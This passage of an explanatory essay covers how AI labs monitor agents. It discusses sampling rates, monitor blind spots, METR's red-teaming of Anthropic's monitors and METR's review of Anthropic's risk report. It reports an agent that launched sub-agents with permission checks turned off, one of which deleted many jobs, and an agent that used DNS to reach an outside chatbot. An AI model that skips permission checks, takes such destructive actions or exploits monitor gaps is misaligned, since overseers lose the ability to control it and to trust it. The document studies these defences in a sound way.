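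Only about one escalated transcript in 2.3 million therefore led to an incident, if each incident is counted once. This rate understates the first stage's performance a little, because that stage was built to find internet access rather than misbehaviour. Berkeley's analysts spent 30 seconds on each alert they couldn't dismiss at a glance. At that pace, people would have needed about 77,000 hours to read all the escalated transcripts, which shows why laboratories use AI for this work.

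The search found all four known incidents, but a sample that small is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. Detection also depends on whether the monitor is given the relevant records. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in that set in August, though it dated from January.

The August risk report describes more routine monitoring inside the company. The commentary lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors read.

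| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

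A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts of agents' work each week. That is manageable, but they can't tell from the number how many harmful cases the filter removed. Without that figure, a low number of alarms could mean either that the models behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful cases.

Sampling also limits detection. When traffic is sampled at 0.2%, even a perfect monitor has only a one in 500 chance of checking a particular request. If the harm were visible in each of 100 requests, and each was sampled independently, the chance of checking at least one would be 18%. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the kind of traffic sampled at 0.2%.

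Coverage has also failed in other ways. One employee's agent started other agents, with their permission checks turned off, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. None of the agents was under automated monitoring, and one deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

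Speed matters as much as it did for Tom. Rein cites a case from OpenAI in which an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. That response works well for an investigation but would be too slow to stop a bank transfer.

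### How far to trust present monitoring

Monitors need adaptive testing for the same reason style checks do. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to the commentary. Anthropic has fixed some of them. That exercise is more informative than monitoring another month of ordinary traffic, in which few agents may try to avoid detection.

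*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's outside assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk as low. The reviewers' best guess was to agree, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

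Jurkovic and colleagues call Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based their fairly brief review solely on the company's internal report and did not run new tests of the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but redacted nothing from it, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

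The review points to a weakness also present in IdentityMailer's tests on phishing emails whose authors weren't trying to sound like the supposed senders. A monitor's success at catching models that leave obvious evidence is weak evidence that it would catch models that could hide it. If monitoring works today mainly because agents are bad at hiding what they do, its detection rate could fall with the next model, even if the monitor stays the same.

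Anomaly monitoring is still worth having as one layer. A fixed rule catches only the harms that someone anticipated, while a monitor can flag an agent that suddenly starts looking up strange addresses or reading files unrelated to its task. The laboratory already has the records, and a flag can help reviewers decide which to read first. Even a monitor that misses most harmful runs may find a problem that leads to a new rule.

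Relying on anomaly detection as the main defence is much harder to justify. It will often flag harmless changes, such as an agent finding a better way to do its job, and it can miss harmful behaviour that is usual for the agent, as in 9 of the 43 runs. A capable agent would also start with an advantage over Dana's impersonator, because it would be imitating its own style and habits.

For the payment agent, the firm should keep the hold on new bank accounts whatever the monitor reports. It should store the agent's logs where the agent can't edit them. It should also have someone regularly read a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm, because only those runs can show how much the monitor misses.
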